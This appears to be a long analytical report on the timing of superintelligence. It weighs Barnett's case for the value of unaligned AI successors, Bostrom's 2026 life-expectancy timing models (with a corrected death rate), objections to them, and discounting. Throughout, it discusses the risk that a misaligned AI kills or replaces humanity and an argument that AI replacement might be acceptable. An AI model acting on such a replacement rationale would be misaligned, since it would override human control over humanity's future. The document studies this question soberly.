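Barnett has developed this into an argument against the impersonal case for delay. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he judges unaligned AIs, meaning those that do not share the goals people wanted to give them, from three moral positions. These positions give priority to different things: filling the universe with happy beings, the survival of the human species for its own sake, and the people who are alive now or soon will be. He argues that someone who holds the first position has little reason to think a future run by such AIs would be worse than one run by humans.

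Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in any sufficiently complex mind. He points out that people get real satisfaction from luxury wristwatches. If an AI felt something similar about making paperclips, a utilitarian would have to count that satisfaction, even though the goal seems worthless. AIs also learn from human writing, so they may acquire human moral ideas, and most humans are not utilitarians anyway. He adds that a universe owned by a few billion very rich people might contain less happiness than one with a vast population of AIs living modestly.

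An AI safety researcher who replied in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thinks Barnett is wrong about where most future value would come from. The researcher argues that minds designed to have good lives could have far more well-being, for the same computing power, than minds that happen to enjoy their work, so most of the value would come from whoever set out to create it. The researcher also expects thoughtful humans to agree more with one another than with AIs about what is good. Two civilisations that both tried to create good experiences might still differ a hundredfold in how much value they created, because they had different ideas of a good experience.

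Happy lives could be created even if most people didn't care about creating them. If nine people in ten wanted status, they might spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and the tenth could buy computing power cheaply and use it to create those lives.

Barnett answers that happiness is worth the same whether a being creates it for itself or for somebody else, so selfish AIs could also fill the universe with value. That is true, but selfish beings who don't want to create others might remain few. The researcher also expects AIs trained by current methods to want particular things to happen in the world, without caring about their own experiences.

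Another participant imagines a million possible sets of values. Humanity holds some of them, including yours. AIs hold a random selection, and if they hold a thousand, the chance that yours is among them is one in a thousand. This is a good reason for anyone to expect more from humans than from an unknown AI. But the selection would not be random if training on human writing pulled AIs towards human values, and the model leaves out how many resources the people who share your values would control.

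Neither side has evidence about what an AI civilisation would be like. *Balancing safety and waste* gives some reasons to hope that AIs will be moral by default, but warns that relying on this "would be a terrible plan". A practical reason to keep humans in control for now is that they can still create AIs and hand over power if they later conclude that AIs would make better use of the stars. They can't reconsider if an AI has already killed them. A remark in *There are two moral worldviews* suggests that AI that truly shared our values would replace us only if that were the right thing to do.

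To see how much Barnett's argument could change, let *r* be the value of the AI civilisation as a share of the value of the human one it replaces. Extinction then destroys only 1 − *r* of the future, and the break-even risk reduction becomes roughly

*D* / (*T* × (1 − *r*)).

With a future of a billion years and *r* at 0.9, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of one million years instead of 10 million. Even if *r* were 0.999, it would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. To defeat the impersonal case for delay, Barnett therefore has to show that AI successors would have, on average, almost exactly as much value as humans would, or more, not just a great deal of value.

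If the average value of *r* were exactly one, the distant future would cancel out, leaving only the effects on people alive today, and Barnett's preferred comparison would be the right one. But someone can be very unsure about *r* without expecting it to average one. The impersonal view strongly favours safety if the average is a little below one, but if it is a little above one, the same view favours letting AI replace us, which Barnett himself does not want. Someone may have good reasons to reject both conclusions, but those reasons come from caring especially about humans or about people who already exist.

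### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves

Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction would be bad beyond the harm to the people who die, even if no AI took our place. Suppose everybody freely decides not to have children, and the last human dies contentedly a century later. Jan Narveson sees nothing wrong with this. He thinks utilitarians should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called it "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit agreed with Sidgwick. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

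If Narveson is right, extinction caused by AI would still be the worst catastrophe in history, because it would kill 8.3 billion people. But it would be bad for the same reasons as any other mass killing, and the break-even figure would stay near 0.75 percentage points per year. That figure might fall somewhat if people saw the end coming. In an ordinary disaster, the dying can hope that their children will survive or that others will continue their work. People who knew that everyone was about to die could hope for neither, and their despair would add to the harm. An AI that killed everyone without warning would not cause this despair.

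A few philosophers think that human life contains so much suffering that it would be better if nobody existed. For them, a long future makes matters worse, so Bostrom's argument would favor extinction. Nearly all of them still oppose killing people to cause it. David Benatar, the best known, accepts only a gradual extinction in which people choose not to have children.

Many positions lie between Narveson's and Bostrom's. A person might doubt that creating more happy people makes the world better and still think extinction would destroy things that matter, such as unfinished scientific work, music and the memory of everyone who has died. Suppose someone considers these losses only nine times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Extinction is then ten times as bad as the deaths alone, and the break-even figure falls from 0.75 to 0.075 percentage points per year. That person would accept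 a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point but reject one that lowered it by half a point, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian would accept both.

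## The best launch date for people alive today

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put survival ahead of speed because so many people might live in the future. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) leaves those people out. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if each of them wants the highest possible life expectancy, and he answers with a series of increasingly complex models.

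Some writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people who refuse to build it are not safe, since they will still die of disease or old age. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient may live for several more months, with a small and slowly growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation is far more dangerous on the day, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for the surgeon to become more skilful, and risk dying first. The operation represents launching superintelligence, and the surgeon's growing skill represents safety research.

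Launching AI resembles risky heart surgery in that both going ahead and waiting are dangerous, but the comparison exaggerates the urgency. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years. The patient also decides only for themselves, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk at once, including people who feel well and people who said no.

### Launch now or never

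In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do. Without it, the average person lives another 40 years. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good and lives another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching gives people a longer expected life when

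(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

The threshold is high because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence could add only 20 years to the average life, people should refuse any risk above 33 percent. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77 percent.

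Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of building one. But it might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. The model leaves out that outcome, and including it would lower the chance people could accept.

A bigger problem is that hardly anyone has to choose between acting now and never acting. A patient might accept terrible odds if no other operation were ever possible, but refuse the same odds if a better surgeon were arriving next month. The 97 percent figure therefore counts against a permanent ban but is almost irrelevant to a five-year pause.

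### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's next model lets people choose the launch date. Let *m*₀ be the hazard rate for death before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent. Let *p* be the risk that a launch at a given moment kills everyone. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate *r*, so after *t* years it falls from *p*₀ to *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, from 20 percent to 18 and then to 16.2, *r* is about 0.105. This is slightly more than 0.1 because the formula lowers the risk continuously through the year.

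Suppose that people could launch today but are thinking of waiting one more year. A launch now gives each of them a chance of 1 − *p* of living another 1/*m*₁ years. Waiting raises that chance by about *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*₁ years, and they also live through the year itself. Against this, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and so losing (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

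1 + *rp*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should therefore wait until the risk falls to the threshold (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), then launch. With the risk falling 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent reaches it after about 0.7 years, and one that starts at 50 percent takes a little over nine years.

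A rough calculation shows why the two waits differ so much. When the risk is 20 percent, another year of research lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each loses an 80 percent chance of a very long life. That is also a loss of two points, so the gain and loss cancel out. When the risk is 50 percent, a year of research lowers it by five points, and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points. By the end of the nine-year wait, 21 percent of people have died of ordinary causes and the launch carries a 19 percent risk for the rest. Each person's overall chance of reaching the long life is therefore 64 percent, compared with 50 percent under an immediate launch.

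The table gives the waits that Bostrom calculates for other cases, along with the threshold for each rate of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
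| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits occur when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If research is very fast, the system is soon safe and there is no reason to wait longer. If research is very slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls. With no progress at all, *r* is zero and the threshold returns to 97 percent, because waiting is then no better than never launching.

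People who repeated this calculation every year would not put off the launch forever, as long as safety research continued. There would always be a living population with about 40 years left, but each year of research would bring the remaining risk closer to the threshold for launching.

Missing the best date by a few years reduces expected life only slightly. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch gives an expected life of 1,120 years. Waiting the ideal eight months adds about ten months to that. Waiting five years instead shortens it by about 26 years, or a little over 2 percent.

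### The death rate in the model

These waits depend heavily on *m*₀, and 2.5 percent a year is much too high for a delay of a few years. At that rate, about 570,000 people would die each day, but Bostrom puts daily deaths at 170,000 in the same paper.

The error comes from converting average remaining lifespan into a constant death rate. If people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year, that chance must be one in 40. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths will come decades from now. The constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years. It implies that 22 percent of people will die within ten years, while the UN projections imply about 8 percent. The error doesn't affect the launch-or-never model, which depends only on the 40-year average, but it matters a great deal when people are deciding whether to wait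 five years.

The following recalculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, changes only the death rate in his model, from 2.5 percent to the actual rate of about 0.75 percent. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, the threshold drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent (0.0068/0.113). The wait grows from eight months to about 11 years if the risk starts at 20 percent, and from nine years to about 20 if it starts at 50 percent.

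A constant death rate of 0.75 percent is too low for a long wait, however, since it would mean that people live another 133 years on average without any help from AI. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. Judging from UN projections, about 0.9 percent of those still alive will die in the tenth year. The rule can account for this, because a decision to wait one more year depends only on how many people will die in that year. The middle row of the next table assumes that the death rate keeps rising at the same pace after the tenth year.

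| Death rate before the launch | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom) | none | 8 months | 9 years |
| 0.75% a year, rising with age | 4 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 0.75% a year, constant | 5 years | 11 years | 20 years |

The true values lie between those in the top and bottom rows, and for waits of this length they are much closer to the bottom. The change is largest where people disagree most about AI. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and expects research to cut it by a tenth each year, should launch immediately on Bostrom's figures but wait about four years on the corrected ones. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is best under Bostrom's model, despite even odds of killing everybody. With the rising death rate, the best wait is about 12 years.

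The correction does not always favour delay. If the risk is already 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best at either death rate. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait for a starting risk of 20 percent grows only from 2.6 years to a little over four. All these figures assume, as Bostrom does, that a successful launch ends almost all deaths, and hurrying would be worth less if it did not.

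### A short pause at the end

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety research always reduces the risk at the same rate. Bostrom drops both in what he calls a multiphase model. He divides the time before launch into the period before anyone has built a capable enough system and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on the more capable system. Once they have that system, they can test it under controlled conditions, watch for failures as they slowly increase its abilities, and use it to help with the research. They will solve the easiest problems early, so progress will slow again.

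In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for a little under four months, then at 25 percent for a year, at 5 percent for five years and at 2 percent from then on. A risk of 20 percent falls to about 14 percent in the first four months and to 10.5 percent after 16 months, a drop of 9.5 percentage points. The next five years lower it by only 2.4 points, to about 8 percent. About 3.7 percent of humanity would die during those five years, so the further delay is not worthwhile.

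Bostrom's best pause in this case is the same 16 months, although his calculation also includes discounting, a better quality of life after launch and a dislike of risk. Correcting the death rate therefore changes the short pause less than it changes the earlier results. The correction matters more for a risk that starts at 50 percent. Bostrom again finds 16 months, but the simple rule with a death rate of 0.75 percent gives a little over six years, because even the slow research then removes enough risk to justify the deaths.

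The best pause in his results is repeatedly about four months, 16 months, or six years and four months, which are the points when he assumes research slows down. It is reasonable to expect a burst of progress once the real system exists, but the length of the best pause depends mostly on how long that burst lasts, and he offers no data on this. If progress at 25 percent lasted five years instead of one, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 percent would be more than five years at the actual death rate.

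Bostrom also finds that, in many of his scenarios, people should speed up the work that comes before the pause if they can. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and research until then would cut the risk by 5 percent a year. Those five years would lower the risk by the same 2.4 percentage points whether they came before the burst of progress or after it. People who could skip them would do better to build the system now, pause for 16 months and launch with a risk of 10.5 percent.

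If the early research cut the risk by 10 percent a year, the five years would be worth about 4.3 points. That is slightly more than the loss from deaths at the actual rate, so hurrying would gain almost nothing. The advice to hurry therefore depends on how useful today's safety research is, and people in the field disagree about that.

Bostrom's advice also depends on developers being able to stop. A company that rushes ahead and then pauses for 16 months needs a 16-month lead, or rivals who agree to pause as well. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a small number of months. If competition made the pause impossible, developers would have given up five years of safety research and then launched at the full 20 percent risk, so following only the first half of the advice may leave people worse off than ignoring it.

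### The old, the ill and the young

Applying Bostrom's rule to individuals reveals large conflicts of interest that an average death rate hides. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10 percent a year. A 90-year-old with a 20 percent chance of dying each year should want a launch as soon as the risk is below about two thirds. Someone with a 1 percent chance of dying each year should want to wait until the risk is below 8 percent.

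A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone, so *m*₀ equals *m*₁, the threshold is zero, and waiting is better for as long as they stay young. If their death rate rose to 0.2 percent a year by age 40, they would then accept a risk of about 1.2 percent. A risk that began at 20 percent would still be 2.4 percent by then, so they would want to wait a little longer.

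The median age is a little over 30, so the typical person's death rate is far below the average, which deaths among the old push up. The launch date that maximizes humanity's total years of life is therefore much earlier than the date most people would choose for themselves. Neither date is obviously fairer. If the majority voted for its own interests, old people would die during a delay meant to protect the young, but the earlier date would expose the young to a danger they have little reason to accept.

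Seriously ill people are in the same position as the very old. Poor people may also gain from an earlier date, because they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it brings plenty. Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, and the difference in age offsets only part of this gap.

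Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch because it gives more weight to benefits for the old, the ill and the poor. The old and the ill also don't have time to wait for better odds of a good outcome.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. A woman of 85 has few years left, but she has already had more life than a child who may die at 40. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's whole lifespans than the years they have lived so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him to favor the 10-year-old just for having lived less so far. On his measure the two have equal claims, because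 both would die at 30 without the drug.

On the view most favourable to delay, which he calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much beyond 70 adds little. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 anyway gains almost nothing from an extra thousand years and could lose 40 years in a failed launch. An 80-year-old has little to gain or lose. The best launch date is therefore much later, unless superintelligence would also make life far better in the years before 70.

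Bostrom thinks the full cup seems plausible only because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness. In a study he cites, doctors asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, even in poor health, but weaker evidence about the value of a thousand years, because the doctors asked about only one year.

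Affection between generations might reduce the conflict between old and young. A grandmother may prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out, though they might still bring the two sides' preferred dates closer together.

### A risk to everyone and the death of some

In a footnote, Bostrom says that one could read the risk more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A reader pointed out that, in the launch-or-never model, this makes a 97 percent chance of killing everyone exactly as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find it monstrous for eight billion people to die so that about 250 million could live longer.

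The reader argued that the gamble is even worse than the massacre for anyone who cares at all about what happens afterwards. The 250 million survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild civilisation, but the gamble would most likely kill everyone.

Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable". The model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, and it does not account for who gains and who loses. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. People who dislike unequal outcomes also have a reason to prefer the gamble, since everyone would live or die together.

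The reader answered that the same objection applies to the more careful models, only with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date in the timing model is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. Launching then is equivalent to killing almost a third of humanity so that the others can live longer.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance might excuse a government that fails to stop a launch. It is a much weaker excuse for the company that launches, which would knowingly do something that might kill everyone. His point about equality is sound, but it shows only that the gamble is better than the massacre in one respect.

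The objection shows that a longer life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch, because most people refuse to trade lives in this way when they can see the victims. It does not refute the arithmetic of life expectancy. The break-even figure of 0.75 percentage points per year uses the same arithmetic, since it comes from weighing a small risk to everyone against the certain deaths of a few. Giving extra weight to deaths caused by AI lowers that figure and lengthens the best wait.

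### What people want and who decides

Other readers objected to the paper's moral basis. One wrote that ordinary people also want happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand, none of which is captured by a count of healthy years. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said that concern for children favours a later date and concern for parents an earlier one. He added that AI might help people understand a world whose technology most of them already find baffling. He admitted that he had "(lamely)" left one of the wishes, that the world not end, for future work.

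He also said that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. It may be one part of a better view, and he wanted to find out what that part implies by itself. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a launch date calculated from one part of morality is not yet advice, because the other parts may favor a different date.

Another reader objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality. The launch-or-never model does imply this. If a medieval king could have offered his contemporaries a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years and a 96 percent chance of extinction, he would have raised their life expectancy. The calculation would have left out everyone born since.

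Bostrom replied that governments usually decide on an even narrower basis, giving little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, or even to foreigners alive today. The reader answered that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over many decades, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

Even a modest concern for later generations allows a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and people die at the rate Bostrom assumes, someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected life for those generations could wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

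Häggström also makes a more basic objection about preferences. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He doubts that they would name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, and expects them to find the question bizarre. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want and that Bostrom's models describe it better. He rejects such paternalism when pursuing a longer life means accepting a large chance that everyone dies.

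Häggström is guessing what people would say, without a survey. A defender of Bostrom's paper cites Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. This suggests that many people care less about distant generations than Häggström does, but not that they would risk their own lives and their children's for a treatment they have never seen.

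The surgery analogy raises the question of consent, because doctors do not operate on a competent patient who refuses. One reader complained that Bostrom's analysis gives the patient's wishes no role. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. Similarly, he said, one can study the effects of different launch dates without deciding who should choose the date. He expects that the actual decision will not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he wants to help the people involved see what is at stake.

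This answers the charge that he wants a planner to decide for everyone. It does not answer Häggström's demand that a solid majority agree, because calculating the best date does not give anyone permission to act on it. Even a majority vote would not make a launch fully analogous to surgery, because a patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, while the majority would also risk the lives of those who voted against the launch.

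Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. A reader predicted that people would use the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Bostrom states his restrictions near the start, so a careful reader will not be misled. But his conclusion that superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal condition omits them, and it is much easier to repeat than the assumptions behind it.

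## How discounting changes the comparison

Almost all the calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. Economists usually discount later benefits, giving them less weight. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit 23 years away counts for half as much as the same benefit today, and one 500 years away counts for less than a millionth as much. Discounting weakens the impersonal case for waiting because it reduces the value of the distant future that extinction would destroy. It also reduces the value of the very long lives that people might gain from AI, which weakens the case for hurrying.

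### Reasons to count later benefits less

Some people discount out of impatience, giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. This is called pure time preference. Someone who discounts this way at a rate of 3 percent a year would choose 98 days without pain this year over 100 next year, even if they were sure of living to enjoy either.

Economists also discount because later recipients will probably be richer, so an additional $1,000 will do less for them. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people will be about 22 percent richer in ten years. On a common assumption about how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as income rises, $1,000 will then do about a third less good. This is a reason to discount the prosperity that AI might bring, but not the lives it might save, because dying in 2040 would not be a smaller loss to someone whose income had risen since 2030.

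The remaining reason to discount a future benefit is that the recipient may not be alive to receive it. A patient may die before the cure arrives, or humanity may go extinct. Bostrom counts deaths separately in his models, so he leaves them out of the discount rate to avoid counting them twice.

Economists often combine impatience and rising incomes in one discount rate. If pure time preference is 1 percent, incomes grow 2 percent a year, and an extra dollar is worth about 2 percent less to people for each 1 percent rise in their income, they would discount future dollars at 5 percent a year. That rate may be sensible for judging a new railway, but applying it to extinction discounts lives as if they were money.

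### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose that AI starts a constant stream of benefits on the day of its launch, and that the stream never ends. If people discount at a rate *d*, a stream that starts *D* years late is worth only e^(−*dD*) times as much to them today. The delay loses the share

1 − e^(−*dD*)

of its value. At 3 percent, a one-year delay loses just under 3 percent of the value of all the benefits that AI will ever bring, and a ten-year delay loses 26 percent.

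Let *q* again be the risk from launching now and *p* the risk after the delay. Waiting is better when (1 − *p*)e^(−*dD*) is greater than 1 − *q*, which is the same as

*q* − *p* > (1 − *q*)(e^(*dD*) − 1).

If an immediate launch carries a 10 percent risk, a one-year delay must lower that risk by about 2.7 percentage points to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 3 percent, and by 1.4 points at 1.5 percent. Without discounting, the required reduction is close to zero. The reduction required at 3 percent is more than three times the 0.75 points required when counting deaths. At that rate, a delay of more than three and a half years would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe.

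These figures leave out something important. They count only the benefits of AI, as if people had nothing to lose in a catastrophe except what AI would have given them. Let *b* be the value of a year of life without AI as a share of a year with it. People enjoy *b* each year while they wait, and the condition becomes

*q* − *p* > (1 − *q* − *b*)(e^(*dD*) − 1).

The table gives the break-even risk reduction, in percentage points, when the risk starts at 10 percent. "Never" means that even removing the whole risk would not make up for the delay.

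| Discount rate | One year, life without AI counts for nothing | One year, life without AI half as good | Five years, counts for nothing | Five years, half as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 1.5% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 3% | 2.7 | 1.2 | never | 6.5 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.1 | never | never |

If life without AI is already nine tenths as good as life with it, the break-even figure is zero at every discount rate. If it is better than that, waiting is worthwhile even when it does nothing for safety, because people who discount the future benefit from putting off a disaster. So impatience is a reason to hurry only for people who expect AI to make their lives much better, as many of the very poor might.

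### A lasting danger works like a discount rate

People who reject pure time preference must still allow for the chance that humanity will go extinct. If the extinction hazard rate is constant at *h* a year, a benefit due in *t* years arrives with probability e^(−*ht*), which is the same formula as for discounting at a rate *h*. A risk of 20 percent a century is about 0.22 percent a year and gives humanity an expected future of about 450 years. By the earlier fraction *D*/*T*, a one-year delay must then lower the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points to break even, far more than if the future lasted a billion years.

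The philosopher David Thorstad uses this effect to argue against astronomical estimates of the value of preventing extinction. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) sets out his argument. Suppose that each century humanity completes is worth one unit and that every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then four units. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that value to 4.5 units, and removing the risk raises it to five. Making this century perfectly safe therefore adds only one unit, the value of a single century, because all the later centuries are as dangerous as before.

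If the risk is 2 percent a century, the future is worth 49 units, and halving this century's risk still adds half a unit. In Thorstad's model, a tenfold increase in the danger doesn't change the value of halving this century's risk, because the future saved is shorter. Many people who think humanity is in great danger conclude instead that preventing extinction matters more than anything else.

Thorstad's argument undermines only the claim that a tiny reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice. It weakens the case for a short delay much less. On his figures, a one-year delay that cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent would still gain far more than it lost.

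The usual reply is that the risk may be high now but fall later. Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction could be overwhelmingly valuable if the dangerous period were short and the later risk were below 1 percent a century. But he doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or the settlement of other planets would make humanity that safe. Colonies on Mars, for example, would give little protection against a hostile AI.

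Readers of Harris's summary objected that Thorstad leaves out why many people expect the risk to fall, which is that a well-behaved superintelligence could guard humanity against other dangers. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and says it raises too many questions for one paper. One reader defended him by calculating that an AI which permanently halved the risk, from 20 percent a century to 10, would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine. Another answered that a 10 percent risk could persist only if some threat existed that even the most advanced civilisation lacked the ability or resources to defend against, and put the chance of such a threat at about 20 percent.

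Nobody has evidence about the risk of extinction in the year 5000, but even a small chance of a safe future greatly increases humanity's expected survival time. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent a century and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will fall to one in 10,000. The safe future would last a million years on average, so this person should expect more than 10,000 years overall. The break-even figure for a one-year delay is then about 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.2. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires either near certainty that the risk will stay high or a refusal to let a 1 percent possibility decide the matter, which many people would consider a not unreasonable position.

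### Longer lives and better lives

For people alive today, discounting makes a very long life much less attractive. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, while the 40 years the average person has left count as 18. In Bostrom's launch-or-never model, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. It would be about 28 percent if everyone had exactly 40 years left, because everyone would then live through the near years, which count most.

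Discounting also lengthens the best wait. In Bostrom's timing model, people should launch once the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *d* + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. The only change is the discount rate *d* in the denominator. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the threshold from 19 percent to 15 and adds about two years to the wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best policy changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years.

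The model gives this result because it assumes that a year before the launch is as good as a year after it. An impatient person has more to lose and less to gain from a launch, because failure destroys the next few decades, which count almost in full, while success adds centuries that count for little.

Bostrom then lets AI improve life as well as lengthen it, and the effect of discounting can reverse. Someone who expects life after AI to be twice as good loses something every year they wait, and the more impatient they are, the more this loss matters compared with gains in the distant future. It follows from his equations that discounting favours speed once life after AI is more than

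1 + (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*r*

times as good as life before it. With the risk falling by a tenth each year, this is 1.23 at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent and only 1.06 at the actual rate of about 0.75 percent.

The next table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. The figures for the lower death rate are this report's recalculation, not Bostrom's. They are based on a constant death rate, which makes the longest waits slightly too long.

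| Discounting and life after AI | Risk starts at 20%, death rate 2.5% | Starts at 20%, death rate 0.75% | Starts at 50%, death rate 2.5% | Starts at 50%, death rate 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, equally good | 8 months | 11 years | 9 years | 20 years |
| 3%, equally good | 2.6 years | 14 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 3%, twice as good | none | 2.4 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 3%, ten times as good | none | none | 4 years | 7 years |

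Correcting the death rate made long waits look much better in the basic model. But for someone who discounts at 3 percent and expects life to become twice as good, most of that change disappears when the risk starts at 20 percent, and the best wait is about two and a half years instead of 11. Once the death rate is realistic, the case for hurrying depends less on the people who die waiting and more on how much better life would be for those who survive. Bostrom uses factors of two and ten as illustrations, since nobody has measurements of this improvement.

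With a 3 percent discount rate and Bostrom's death rate, people should wait to launch AI whenever the risk is above 34 percent and falling by a tenth each year, however good life after AI would be. Another year of research then improves their chance of reaching that life by enough to outweigh the risk of dying that year and the discount for delay.

Bostrom's last adjustment is for people who value additional years less when they already expect many. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Using estimates from health economics, he raises each person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74. If life after AI is twice as good, the best wait grows from zero to 1.1 years when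 the risk starts at 20 percent, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years when it starts at 50 percent.

These preferences are mildly cautious. A person who held them would refuse the coin flip but accept a gamble that doubled their total as long as the chance of dying was below 40 percent. Many people would surely refuse that as well. The estimates also come from questions about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value centuries of life.

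### Wealth, longevity and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an economics paper, considers how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In its simplest version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a risk of killing everyone. The discount rate makes no difference in this version because the higher income and the loss of life would both be permanent, so discounting shrinks them in the same proportion.

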